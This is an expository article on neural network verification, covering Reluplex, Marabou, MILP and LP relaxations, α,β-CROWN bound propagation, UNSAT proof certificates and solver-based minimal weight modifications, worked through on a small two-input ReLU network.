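# Neural network verifiers and their use to find and certify changes to trained weights

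## What a verifier is asked, and how the question turns to weights

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network and a stated property, and tries to establish whether the property holds for every input in some set, whereas testing can only sample the set. It returns either a verdict that the property holds or an input that breaks it. An early landmark, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), proved safety rules for the prototype networks of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Since 2020, the builders of such tools have compared them in an annual competition. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) used the same solvers to search for a small change to the network itself that would alter its outputs on fixed inputs.

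### A network small enough to compute by hand

A feed-forward network consists of layers of neurons, each of which holds a number. The first layer holds the input. Each neuron in a later layer multiplies the previous layer's values by its weights, adds the products and a constant called its bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Most of this work uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases. In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron per label and usually no activation, and the network predicts the label with the highest output.

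Goldberger and colleagues explain their method on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. All its biases are zero, so eight weights describe it completely:

h1 = ReLU(1·x1 − 2·x2)
h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − 1·x2)

y1 = 1·h1 − 1·h2
y2 = −1·h1 + 1·h2

For the input (3, 4), the sums entering the hidden neurons are 3 − 8 = −5 and 6 − 4 = 2, and ReLU turns them into (0, 2). The outputs are (−2, 2), so the network assigns label 2.

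### The verification query

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on outputs. The question is whether some input x satisfies P while N(x) satisfies Q. Usually Q describes a violation, so SAT (satisfiable) means that the property fails, and the verifier returns a violating input. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers follow the same convention and read every specification as the definition of a counterexample.

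The best-known property is local robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if it gives the same label as x to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. For the small network at (3, 4), P requires x1 to be within δ of 3 and x2 within δ of 4, and Q requires y1 ≥ y2, so a tie counts as a violation.

With δ = 0.5, the sum entering h1 is at most 3.5 − 7 = −3.5, so h1 is always zero. The sum entering h2 stays between 0.5 and 3.5, so y1 lies between −3.5 and −0.5, y2 lies between 0.5 and 3.5, and the answer is UNSAT. With δ = 1, the sum entering h2 can drop to 4 − 5 = −1. At the input (2, 5), both hidden neurons give zero, the outputs tie at (0, 0), and the answer is SAT. The answer changes from UNSAT to SAT at δ = 2/3, where 2·x1 − x2 first reaches zero at the corner (3 − δ, 4 + δ) of the square.

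At δ = 1 the neuron h2 is *unstable*, meaning its incoming sum can be positive or negative within the set under study, so a verifier has to consider both linear pieces of the ReLU. Such neurons account for much of the computation in verification, since n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of pieces. Katz and colleagues proved that answering these queries for ReLU networks is NP-complete, even when P and Q are plain lists of linear constraints.

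Other properties encode a rule that an engineer wrote. One collision-avoidance rule in *Reluplex* covers an intruder that is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and flying almost directly at the aircraft (a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians). The aircraft is moving at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. P is the list of these bounds. In this situation the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The network scores five advisories and chooses the one with the lowest score, so Q is the condition that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

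A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. A method can easily be sound without being complete. The calculation for δ = 0.5 tracked only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. It is sound because the true values cannot leave the bounds, but it is not complete. In the small network, y1 + y2 is zero for every input, but the bounds place y1 between −3.5 and −0.5 and y2 between 0.5 and 3.5, which shows only that the sum lies between −3 and 3. The method would therefore return "unknown" for the true property "the sum stays below 1". Exact solvers avoid this but take longer to run, and in practice completeness is limited anyway by a timeout, which each competition instance includes.

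Soundness is also hard to test from the outside. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the input the verifier returned, but there is no equally simple check for an UNSAT answer. One benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) therefore contains only queries whose correct answer is SAT, some of them with counterexamples that the usual attacks struggle to find. A verifier that answers UNSAT on any of these queries very likely has a bug.

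A property that a solver proves may not hold for the deployed network, because many solvers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, with rounding at every step. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the new version of the query language that most tools share, makes this choice explicit. To treat the network as a function on the real numbers, whoever writes the query has to declare the variables as real, and so accepts that the result may be unsound for the network as it runs.

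### The solvers underneath

Three kinds of general-purpose solver recur in this field. A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding values that minimise a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Algorithms solve LPs in polynomial time, and commercial solvers handle very large ones. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some variables to be whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record which side of zero a ReLU's input is on, which linear inequalities alone cannot express, but solvers are no longer guaranteed to finish in polynomial time.

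In an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, one component handles the logic and picks a case, such as one neuron on and another off, while a second component checks whether the arithmetic for that case has a solution. For ReLU networks this is normally linear real arithmetic, which allows multiplication only if at least one factor is a constant. LPs and MILPs have the same restriction, and it isn't a problem as long as the weights are the constants.

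### From unknown inputs to unknown weights

In ordinary verification they are. In the term 2·x1 the 2 is a fixed number and x1 is the unknown.

Now hold the input at (3, 4) and let the weights move. Write w1 to w4 for the changes to the four hidden-layer weights and w5 to w8 for the changes to the four output weights. The second hidden neuron becomes

h2 = ReLU(3·(2 + w2) + 4·(−1 + w4)).

Inside the ReLU this is still linear. The input values 3 and 4 have become the coefficients, and the weight changes have taken the place of the inputs. One layer further on, the symmetry breaks:

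y1 = (1 + w5)·h1 + (−1 + w7)·h2.

Here w7 multiplies h2, which depends on w2 and w4, so an unknown multiplies an unknown. If only one layer may change, these products disappear, and Goldberger and colleagues use that restriction to turn the search for a weight change into an ordinary verification query. If the input may vary as well, the restriction no longer removes all the products, because x1·w2 in the first layer is already a product of unknowns.

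The questions that researchers put to a solver therefore differ in what they hold constant:

| Question | Held constant | Unknown | What the solver has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verification | All weights and biases | The input | Does some input in the set violate the property? |
| Modification, pointwise repair | A finite list of inputs, and any weights outside the chosen layers | The weight change | Does some small enough change give every listed input its required output? |
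| Region repair | Any weights outside the chosen layers | The weight change and the input | Does some change make the property hold for every input in the set? |
| Weight-perturbation verification | The trained weights, as the centre of the allowed range | The weight change and the input | Does the property hold for every change in the range and every input in the set? |

In both region repair and weight-perturbation verification, weights and inputs range over sets. Region repair needs one weight setting that works for all inputs, whereas weight-perturbation verification must show that the property holds for every combination of weights and input, so a single bad pair refutes it. In weight-perturbation verification, the input set can be a single point.

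Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, fits ordinary verification and its relatives into one schema:

Q1 p ∈ 𝒫, Q2 x ∈ A: Φ(N_p, x).

Here x is an input from the set A, p is a perturbation from the set 𝒫, N_p is the network under that perturbation, Φ is a linear condition on the values in the network, and each of Q1 and Q2 stands for "there is" or "for all". Someone who injects faults into the memory that stores the weights asks whether there is a p and an x that drive the network into an unsafe state. A certifier needs the network to be safe for all p and all x. The difficulty depends on the order of the quantifiers and on where p enters. A perturbation of the input is added to the input, which leaves the problem linear, whereas a perturbation of the weights multiplies the values passing through the network.

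Wurm shows that letting weights vary makes verification much harder, even without ReLUs. A network without activation functions is a linear map with an offset, and verifying it with fixed weights takes polynomial time. If the weights can range over small intervals, deciding whether a fault exists becomes as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, the problem that defines the complexity class ∃ℝ. It stays this hard even when the width of the intervals shrinks polynomially as the network grows. Wurm's construction uses a single fixed input, so the hardness comes from weights multiplying values that depend on other weights, not from a large input set.

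Therefore, no MILP of polynomial size can capture the general problem unless ∃ℝ equals NP. However, the proof needs a weight that the network uses in two places, as in convolutional layers. Wurm leaves open the case where every weight has its own interval and appears only once, and the case where a single weight is faulty.

### Measuring a change

To say that a change is small, one needs a size for it. List the differences between the old and the new weights. The L1 norm of the change is the sum of their absolute values, and the L∞ norm is the largest of them. Goldberger and colleagues give an example in which the eight weights of the small network differ from those of a modified copy by 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, signs aside. The L1 size is 4 and the L∞ size is 1. (On the input (3, 4) the modified network outputs (−1, 1), so all that movement does not even change the label.)

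A *minimal modification* is the smallest change, in a chosen norm and among a chosen set of weights, that gives the listed inputs their required output. Suppose we want y1 ≥ y2 on the input (3, 4) and may change only the output layer. The hidden values stay at (0, 2), so the condition becomes w7 − w8 ≥ 2. Raising w7 by 1 and lowering w8 by 1 achieves this, with L∞ size 1 and L1 size 2. Raising w7 alone by 2 also works, with the same L1 size but an L∞ size of 2. Minimising L∞ tends to spread a change over many weights, while minimising L1 tends to concentrate it on a few.

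Changing the hidden layer instead takes much smaller adjustments. The sum entering h2 only has to fall from 2 to zero, and because the inputs 3 and 4 multiply any change to w2 and w4, lowering each weight by 2/7 is enough. In the L1 norm, the smallest change is to lower w4 alone by 0.5. A claim that a change is "the smallest possible" therefore means little unless the reader knows which weights were allowed to change.

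### Why use a solver for this

The usual way to change a network's behaviour is to train it further. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) identifies several problems with using this method for repair. Full retraining is slow, can introduce new faults, and needs the original data, which may be private or lost. Fine-tuning on only the faulty inputs takes less computation, but the network may forget some of what it had learned. Neither method guarantees a fix. If training fails, it is unclear whether a fix was impossible or another learning rate would have found one, because gradient descent cannot prove that no better solution exists.

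If a solver finds a change within a given bound (SAT), the changed network gives the required outputs on the listed inputs, subject to the caveat about rounding. If it returns UNSAT, no change within that bound will do. For the output layer of the small network, a bound of 0.9 per weight gives UNSAT and a bound of 1 gives SAT. Repeating the query with different bounds narrows down the size of the minimal modification. That number is useful even to people who don't want to change the network, such as a vendor who wants to know how much tampering a trained-in behaviour will survive.

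The case for minimal changes is weaker than the case for guaranteed ones. Goldberger and colleagues argue that a small change is less likely to disturb inputs on which the network already behaves acceptably. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the query constrains only the listed inputs. In the small network, lowering w4 by 0.5 is the smallest hidden-layer change in the L1 norm that makes y1 equal to y2 on (3, 4). It also produces a tie on every positive input with x2 from (4/3)x1 to 2x1, and all of these inputs had label 2 before, except those with x2 = 2x1.

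## Reluplex and Marabou: networks as linear constraints with case splits

Reluplex checked the neural networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The system's developers first stored its advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. They then trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, and together these need less than 3 MB. The table has seven inputs. The previous advisory takes 5 fixed values and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation takes 9, and each of the 45 combinations has its own network. Each network takes the other five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and five outputs that score the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

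Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to cover the whole continuous range of inputs instead.

### The network as a list of constraints

Reluplex represents each ReLU neuron by two variables, one for the sum that enters the neuron and one for its output. In the small two-input network from the previous section, let z1 and z2 be the sums entering the hidden neurons, and h1 and h2 their outputs. Everything except the ReLUs then becomes a linear equation:

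z1 = x1 − 2·x2
z2 = 2·x1 − x2
y1 = h1 − h2
y2 = −h1 + h2

The conditions P and Q add linear inequalities, such as 2 ≤ x1 ≤ 4 and y1 ≥ y2. What remains is h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2), and each of these is a choice between two linear cases:

inactive: z ≤ 0 and h = 0
active: z ≥ 0 and h = z

Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the query is a linear program. But an ACAS Xu network has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these cases, so Reluplex delays fixing each ReLU for as long as possible.

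### Repairing an assignment before splitting

The name Reluplex combines "ReLU" with "simplex", the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds, and the algorithm repairs the violations one at a time. Each equation defines one variable, called *basic*, in terms of the non-basic ones. The algorithm can change a non-basic variable directly and then recompute the basic ones. To change a basic variable, it first *pivots*, solving that variable's equation for a non-basic variable so that the two swap roles. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable in its equation can move in the direction that would reduce the violation without leaving its own bounds, the constraints have no solution.

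Katz and colleagues let the ReLU pairs be temporarily wrong as well, and repair them with the same moves. If h differs from ReLU(z), Reluplex sets either h to ReLU(z) or z to h.

Take the small network with inputs within 1 of (3, 4), so that x1 lies in [2, 4] and x2 in [3, 5]. The sum z1 is at most 4 − 6 = −2, so the first neuron is always inactive and h1 = 0. The outputs are then −h2 and h2, and the violation y1 ≥ y2 requires h2 = 0. One equation is left, z2 = 2·x1 − x2, along with the pair h2 = ReLU(z2). Slightly simplified, a run that starts with every variable at zero goes as follows:

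1. x1 is below its lower bound, so the solver raises it to 2. The equation gives z2 = 4.
2. x2 is below its lower bound, so the solver raises it to 3. Now z2 = 1.
3. All bounds hold, but h2 is 0 and ReLU(1) is 1. Because h2 has to stay at 0, z2 must fall. It is basic, so the solver pivots and gets x2 = 2·x1 − z2.
4. The solver sets z2 to 0, which makes x2 = 4. Every constraint now holds, and the answer is SAT with the input (2, 4).

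The outputs tie at (0, 0) there, as they do at (2, 5), and the solver never had to split. If the solver had raised h2 to 1 in step 3, it would have broken the bound on h2, and lowering h2 again would have led back to the same broken pair. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits on that pair when the count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. Splitting this way guarantees that the search ends, provided the simplex steps follow a suitable rule.

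Delaying the split reduces work because many ReLUs never need one, and because each split helps to settle others. Reluplex keeps deriving tighter bounds from its equations, as with z1 ≤ −2 above, and whenever a bound rules out one side of zero, the neuron needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the rest. When bounds contradict each other, the solver also checks which split caused the contradiction. If it is eight splits deep and the fifth was the cause, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

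### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Of the four SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for LPs and MILPs, solved three in one second each and timed out on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison tested only how well the solvers find violating inputs, not how well they prove that none exist.

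They then checked ten properties of the kind an engineer would want:

| Property | Networks tested | Outcome | Total time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Holds for 41, timeout on 4 | 109.6 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Violated in 35, holds for 1 | 23.0 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 7.8 |
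| Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 3.5 |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5.4 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 50.1 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
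| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Holds | 27.7 |
| Far-away intruder, on another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 |

Excluding timeouts, the runs took about ten days in total. The first property alone took 1.5 million splits, but its deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47 across the networks tested, far fewer than the 300 ReLUs in each network. The solver therefore ruled out most of the search space without exploring it.

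The 35 violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the property was too strict to allow for this. The violation after "weak left" was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. It had already shown up in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network. Goldberger and colleagues later tried to correct an ACAS Xu network by changing its weights directly.

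Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs of one network. At one of them, the time Reluplex needed to prove robustness grew with the size of the region, from 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 to 221 seconds for 0.025 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1.

### The MILP encoding

Gurobi's poor showing in 2017 may owe something to the way Katz and colleagues wrote the problem down. Their MILP switched the two ReLU cases on and off with a "very large" constant M. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replaced that constant with bounds specific to each neuron. Suppose that z is known to lie between l and u. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable and a single linear equation describes it. Otherwise it needs one binary variable a:

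h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
a is 0 or 1

In the small network with inputs within 0.5 of (3, 4), both hidden neurons are stable, so the encoding needs no binary variable. With inputs within 1, z2 lies in [−1, 5], and the constraints for the second neuron become:

h2 ≥ 0
h2 ≥ z2
h2 ≤ 5·a
h2 ≤ z2 + 1 − a
a is 0 or 1

If a = 0, the third line forces h2 to zero and the second then requires z2 ≤ 0, which is the inactive case. If a = 1, the second and fourth lines give h2 = z2 and the first requires both to be at least zero, which is the active case. The input (2, 5) satisfies the constraints with z2 = −1, a = 0 and h2 = 0, so the MILP is feasible and the solver reports the tie.

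### The triangle relaxation

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, drops the binary variable and uses three linear inequalities:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

For the unstable neuron, the third line is h2 ≤ 5·(z2 + 1)/6. In a plot of h2 against z2, the three lines enclose a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (5, 5). The true ReLU runs along two of its sides. Tjeng and colleagues note that their MILP constraints give the same triangle if the variable a can take any value between 0 and 1.

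The result is a plain LP. Every real behaviour of the network satisfies it, so if the LP has no solution, the property holds. But a solution may be spurious. Suppose we restrict the query to inputs with x2 ≥ 2·x1 and check whether y2 can reach 0.5. On those inputs z2 is never positive, so y2 is zero and the right answer is UNSAT. But at z2 = 0 the triangle allows any h2 up to 5/6, so the LP has a solution with input (2, 4) and y2 = 0.5.

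Ehlers tightens the relaxation by using the LP to minimise and maximise each neuron's value under all constraints, including those of the query, and then building new triangles from the results. In the example, the maximum of z2 under the extra condition x2 ≥ 2·x1 is 0 instead of 5. The neuron is then stable with h2 = 0, and the LP has no solution. In larger networks, a second round of tightening is often worthwhile because the narrower triangles also narrow the bounds in later layers.

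When tightening alone does not settle a query, Ehlers's method splits it into cases. A SAT solver, which handles purely logical constraints, picks the cases, and before each new choice an LP solver checks whether the relaxed network is still feasible. If it isn't, the method finds which neurons contributed to the conflict, and the SAT solver records only their cases so that it never tries that combination again. A shorter record excludes far more combinations.

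### Why bounds matter so much

MILP solvers also solve relaxed problems and split them where the relaxation is too loose. With the correct bounds, the relaxation allows h2 to reach 5/6 at z2 = 0, where the true value is zero. If a single constant M = 5 replaces both bounds, it allows 2.5. With M = 1000 it allows 500, which is so loose that the relaxation excludes almost nothing.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how the bounds affect verification time on a classifier for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Their full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. The average rose to 58 seconds when they computed the bounds for the whole input space instead of the small region around each image. It rose to 4,598 seconds when they used one symmetric constant per neuron instead of separate lower and upper bounds, and the solver spent nearly all of that time computing the bounds.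 To save time on this step, they start with interval arithmetic, which calculates lower and upper limits layer by layer, and solve an LP for a tighter bound only if the neuron might still be stable.

Their results also show that a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard a query is. Two of their MNIST classifiers had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained differently. For input changes of at most 0.1 per pixel, one had 121 unstable neurons on average and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A third network, with 48,064 ReLUs but only 312 unstable ones, took 46 seconds. The time also depended on how many rival labels the bounds could rule out in advance. For the first classifier, the method gave a definite answer on every test image, finding that 4.38% had an adversarial example (a slightly altered image that gets a different label)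 and the rest had none.

Tjeng and colleagues report finding the smallest change that fools an MNIST classifier 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They took the Reluplex times from another group's paper, so the machines may have differed, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. MILP solvers could therefore handle networks when given good bounds, although the 2017 comparison had suggested they could not.

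### Why the problem is NP-complete

No encoding eliminates the need for case analysis unless P = NP. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. Katz and colleagues claimed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The claim is correct, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the original proof.

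To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input as the certificate, checked by running the network on it and looking at the output. But an input consists of real numbers, and they did not show that polynomially many digits are enough to write it down. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of active ReLUs as the certificate. This list is short, and fixing it turns the query into an LP. A standard theorem about LPs then gives the polynomial limit on the number of digits.

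The other half translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a verification query. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The translation gives each variable an input that should be 0 or 1, and replaces "not x" with 1 − x. A clause with the values q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

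which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds up the clauses, and Q requires the sum to equal their number.

The difficulty is to keep the inputs at 0 or 1, because P can only demand that they lie between these values. Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork to reject everything in between, but Sälzer and Lange show that it lets every value from 0 to 1 through. (A later version of the Reluplex paper corrects this.) Their replacement computes

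ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2.

The first two terms add up to the distance between x and 1/2, so the result is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however, they show that the problem takes polynomial time, because a fixed number of LPs covers all the cases. Stable neurons are linear and need no case split, so the limit only has to apply to the unstable ones. This fits the running times that Tjeng and colleagues observed.

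### Marabou and its backends

Marabou began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that still splits cases over an LP but has changed almost everything else, including the original Reluplex procedure.

Marabou's SMT core chooses the next neuron to split on, tracks the bounds that hold in the current branch, and restores the old ones when it backtracks. Within each branch, an LP solver handles the linear constraints. Users can choose between Marabou's own simplex engine and Gurobi, which can be faster but requires a commercial licence. Gurobi can also compute tighter bounds, or solve the whole query as a MILP after Marabou has simplified it. Wu and colleagues added the MILP mode because Gurobi and the SMT core tend to do well on different problems.

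Marabou now uses a procedure called DeepSoI instead of repairing one ReLU pair at a time. DeepSoI adds up how far the current values are from satisfying the ReLU constraints, and searches within the linear relaxation for values that reduce this total. If the total reaches zero, the values describe a real violation of the property. If the search gets stuck, the SMT core splits on the neuron with the greatest estimated influence on the total.

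In a smaller change to how it splits cases, Marabou adds a variable s = h − z, which is never negative, for each ReLU. The active case is then the bound s ≤ 0, and the inactive case is the bound h ≤ 0. Since neither adds an equation, simplex doesn't have to rebuild its tables after a split, which more than halved its running time. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263.

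The ACAS Xu networks are still used as a benchmark. The rules that Ladner and colleagues report for the 2026 competition limit the timeouts of any one benchmark to six hours in total, whereas the first property in the 2017 table alone took 110 hours. The comparison is rough because tools now run on a graphics processor or 64 virtual processor cores, and because the limit doesn't show how long a tool needs or whether it solves everything. Most of the progress comes from faster ways of computing bounds, though α,β-CROWN, a verifier built around such bounds, still uses a MILP on smaller networks.

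### Proofs for UNSAT answers

Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 pivots it measures the accumulated rounding error, and if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶, it recomputes its equations from the original ones. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the answers but doesn't guarantee that they are sound. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends Marabou to produce, with each UNSAT answer, a proof that a much simpler program can check.

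The proof uses Farkas' lemma, which says that if a set of linear equations has no solution within given bounds, one can multiply the equations by suitable numbers and add them to get a single equation that no values within the bounds can satisfy. The multipliers serve as the proof, because finding them takes an LP solver but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

In the small network, for example, inputs within 0.5 of (3, 4) have x1 in [2.5, 3.5] and x2 in [3.5, 4.5]. The first hidden neuron is inactive for these inputs, so a violation again requires h2 = 0. If the solver splits on the second neuron without detecting that it is stable, the proof has two branches.

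In the inactive branch, z2 ≤ 0. The proof uses one equation with the multiplier 1:

2·x1 − x2 − z2 = 0.

Within the bounds, the left-hand side is at least 5 − 4.5 − 0 = 0.5, so it can't be zero.

In the active branch, z2 = h2. Adding z2 − h2 = 0 to the equation above, again with the multiplier 1, gives

2·x1 − x2 − h2 = 0.

Since h2 is zero, the left-hand side is at least 0.5 here too. Both branches are impossible, so no violation exists.

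A full certificate is a tree of this kind that follows the solver's search, with a branching for every split and a list of multipliers at every leaf. It also contains lemmas for bounds that the solver derived along the way, such as the first neuron being inactive, and each lemma has its own multipliers. The checker goes through the tree and confirms every leaf and lemma.

Isac and colleagues report that writing the proofs made Marabou 5.7% slower on average on the ACAS Xu benchmarks, and that checking them usually took considerably less time than the original query. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 queries. The other 67 may include queries with a SAT answer, which have no such certificate. Together, the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of these, and a trusted SMT solver settled the rest.

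The checker could also contain a bug. To address this, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) implement the checker in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The later paper's central theorem is that if the checker's test on the multipliers succeeds, the corresponding verification query is UNSAT. Users then don't have to trust the solver's search or worry about its rounding errors, but they still have to trust the translation of the network file into equations. The caveat about rounding in the deployed network also still applies.

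The remaining obstacle is proof size, which grows with the number of splits, and that number can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that storing a proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. Methods such as those in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) are designed to make proofs smaller, but they probably cannot make all of them short. If every UNSAT query had a polynomial-size proof checkable in polynomial time, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

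## α,β-CROWN and the 2026 competition: how verification scales and where it stops

Marabou passes the linear constraints of every branch to an LP solver. LP solvers are slow on large networks and hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, mostly avoids them and uses *bound propagation*, which computes guaranteed bounds on the neurons layer by layer with the same kind of matrix operations that a network uses to make predictions. The basic version gives looser bounds than an LP. The α and β in the tool's name stand for two sets of adjustable numbers that tighten these bounds.

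### A bound worked by hand

Interval arithmetic treats each neuron separately, so it could not show that y1 + y2 is always zero in the small two-input network. CROWN, the method at the core of α,β-CROWN, works backwards from the output. It writes the quantity of interest as a linear function of the last hidden layer, then of the layer before, until only the inputs remain. For y1 + y2, this takes one step, because (h1 − h2) + (−h1 + h2) cancels to zero before CROWN substitutes any numbers.

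To get past a ReLU, CROWN encloses it between straight lines. For a stable neuron the line is exact. For an unstable neuron, whose incoming sum z lies between l and u, there are two:

h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)
h ≥ α·z, for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line is the top side of the triangle relaxation. A single line with slope α replaces the triangle's two lower sides, and it stays on or below the ReLU for every α in the range.

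Take the small network again, let both inputs range from −1 to 1, and try to prove that y2 stays above −2. The sums z1 = x1 − 2·x2 and z2 = 2·x1 − x2 both range from −3 to 3, so both neurons are unstable, and intervals give only y2 ≥ −3. CROWN starts from y2 = h2 − h1. For a lower bound it replaces h2, which has a positive sign, with its lower line, and h1, which has a negative sign, with its upper line:

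y2 ≥ α·z2 − (z1 + 3)/2
y2 ≥ α·(2·x1 − x2) − (x1 − 2·x2)/2 − 3/2
y2 ≥ (2α − 1/2)·x1 + (1 − α)·x2 − 3/2

A linear function takes its smallest value at a corner of the box, so

y2 ≥ −|2α − 1/2| − (1 − α) − 3/2.

With α = 0 or α = 1 this is −3, no better than intervals. With α = 1/4 it is −2.25.

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) find good slopes by gradient ascent. The bound is a function of α, so ordinary machine-learning software can compute its derivative and move α in small steps that raise the bound. Real networks have one or more slopes for each unstable neuron, and the software adjusts them all together. It can stop at any time, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

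An LP over the triangle relaxation also gives −2.25 here. Xu and colleagues explain that the best slopes reproduce the LP's answer whenever both methods start from the same l and u for each neuron. In deeper networks, bound propagation can do better than the LP because a later layer's l and u depend on slopes in earlier layers. Gradient ascent can tune those slopes too, which changes l and u, whereas the LP keeps them fixed.

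### Split constraints and their multipliers

The true minimum of y2 is −1.5, at the input (−0.5, −1), so the property holds, but the lower bound of −2.25 is too low to prove it. *Branch and bound* splits an undecided problem into cases, bounds each case, and splits again wherever the bound is still too low. For a ReLU network, the natural split is on one unstable neuron, with z ≤ 0 in one case and z ≥ 0 in the other.

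Suppose that the tool has split both neurons, and consider the case where the first is active and the second inactive. Then h1 = z1 and h2 = 0, so no relaxation remains:

y2 = −z1 = −x1 + 2·x2.

This expression has a minimum of −3 over the box, at (1, −1). But z2 is 3 there, so the input doesn't belong to this case, which requires z2 ≤ 0. Plain bound propagation ignores that condition and minimises over the whole box, so it would fail to prove the property even with every neuron fixed. Xu and colleagues pointed out that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete for this reason, and they used an LP solver as a fallback to check whether a combination of splits is possible.

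Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put the condition into the bound itself. Since z2 ≤ 0 in this case, adding β·z2 with a non-negative β can only lower the right-hand side:

y2 ≥ −x1 + 2·x2 + β·(2·x1 − x2).

With β = 1/2 the x1 terms cancel, leaving y2 ≥ 1.5·x2 ≥ −1.5, which is the exact minimum. For a condition z ≥ 0, the method subtracts β·z instead. Each split neuron has its own β, and gradient ascent tunes the β values along with the slopes. They serve the same purpose as the multipliers in Marabou's proofs, and again any permitted value gives a sound bound. Wang and colleagues report that their method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with an LP solver on a standard set of image-classification queries.

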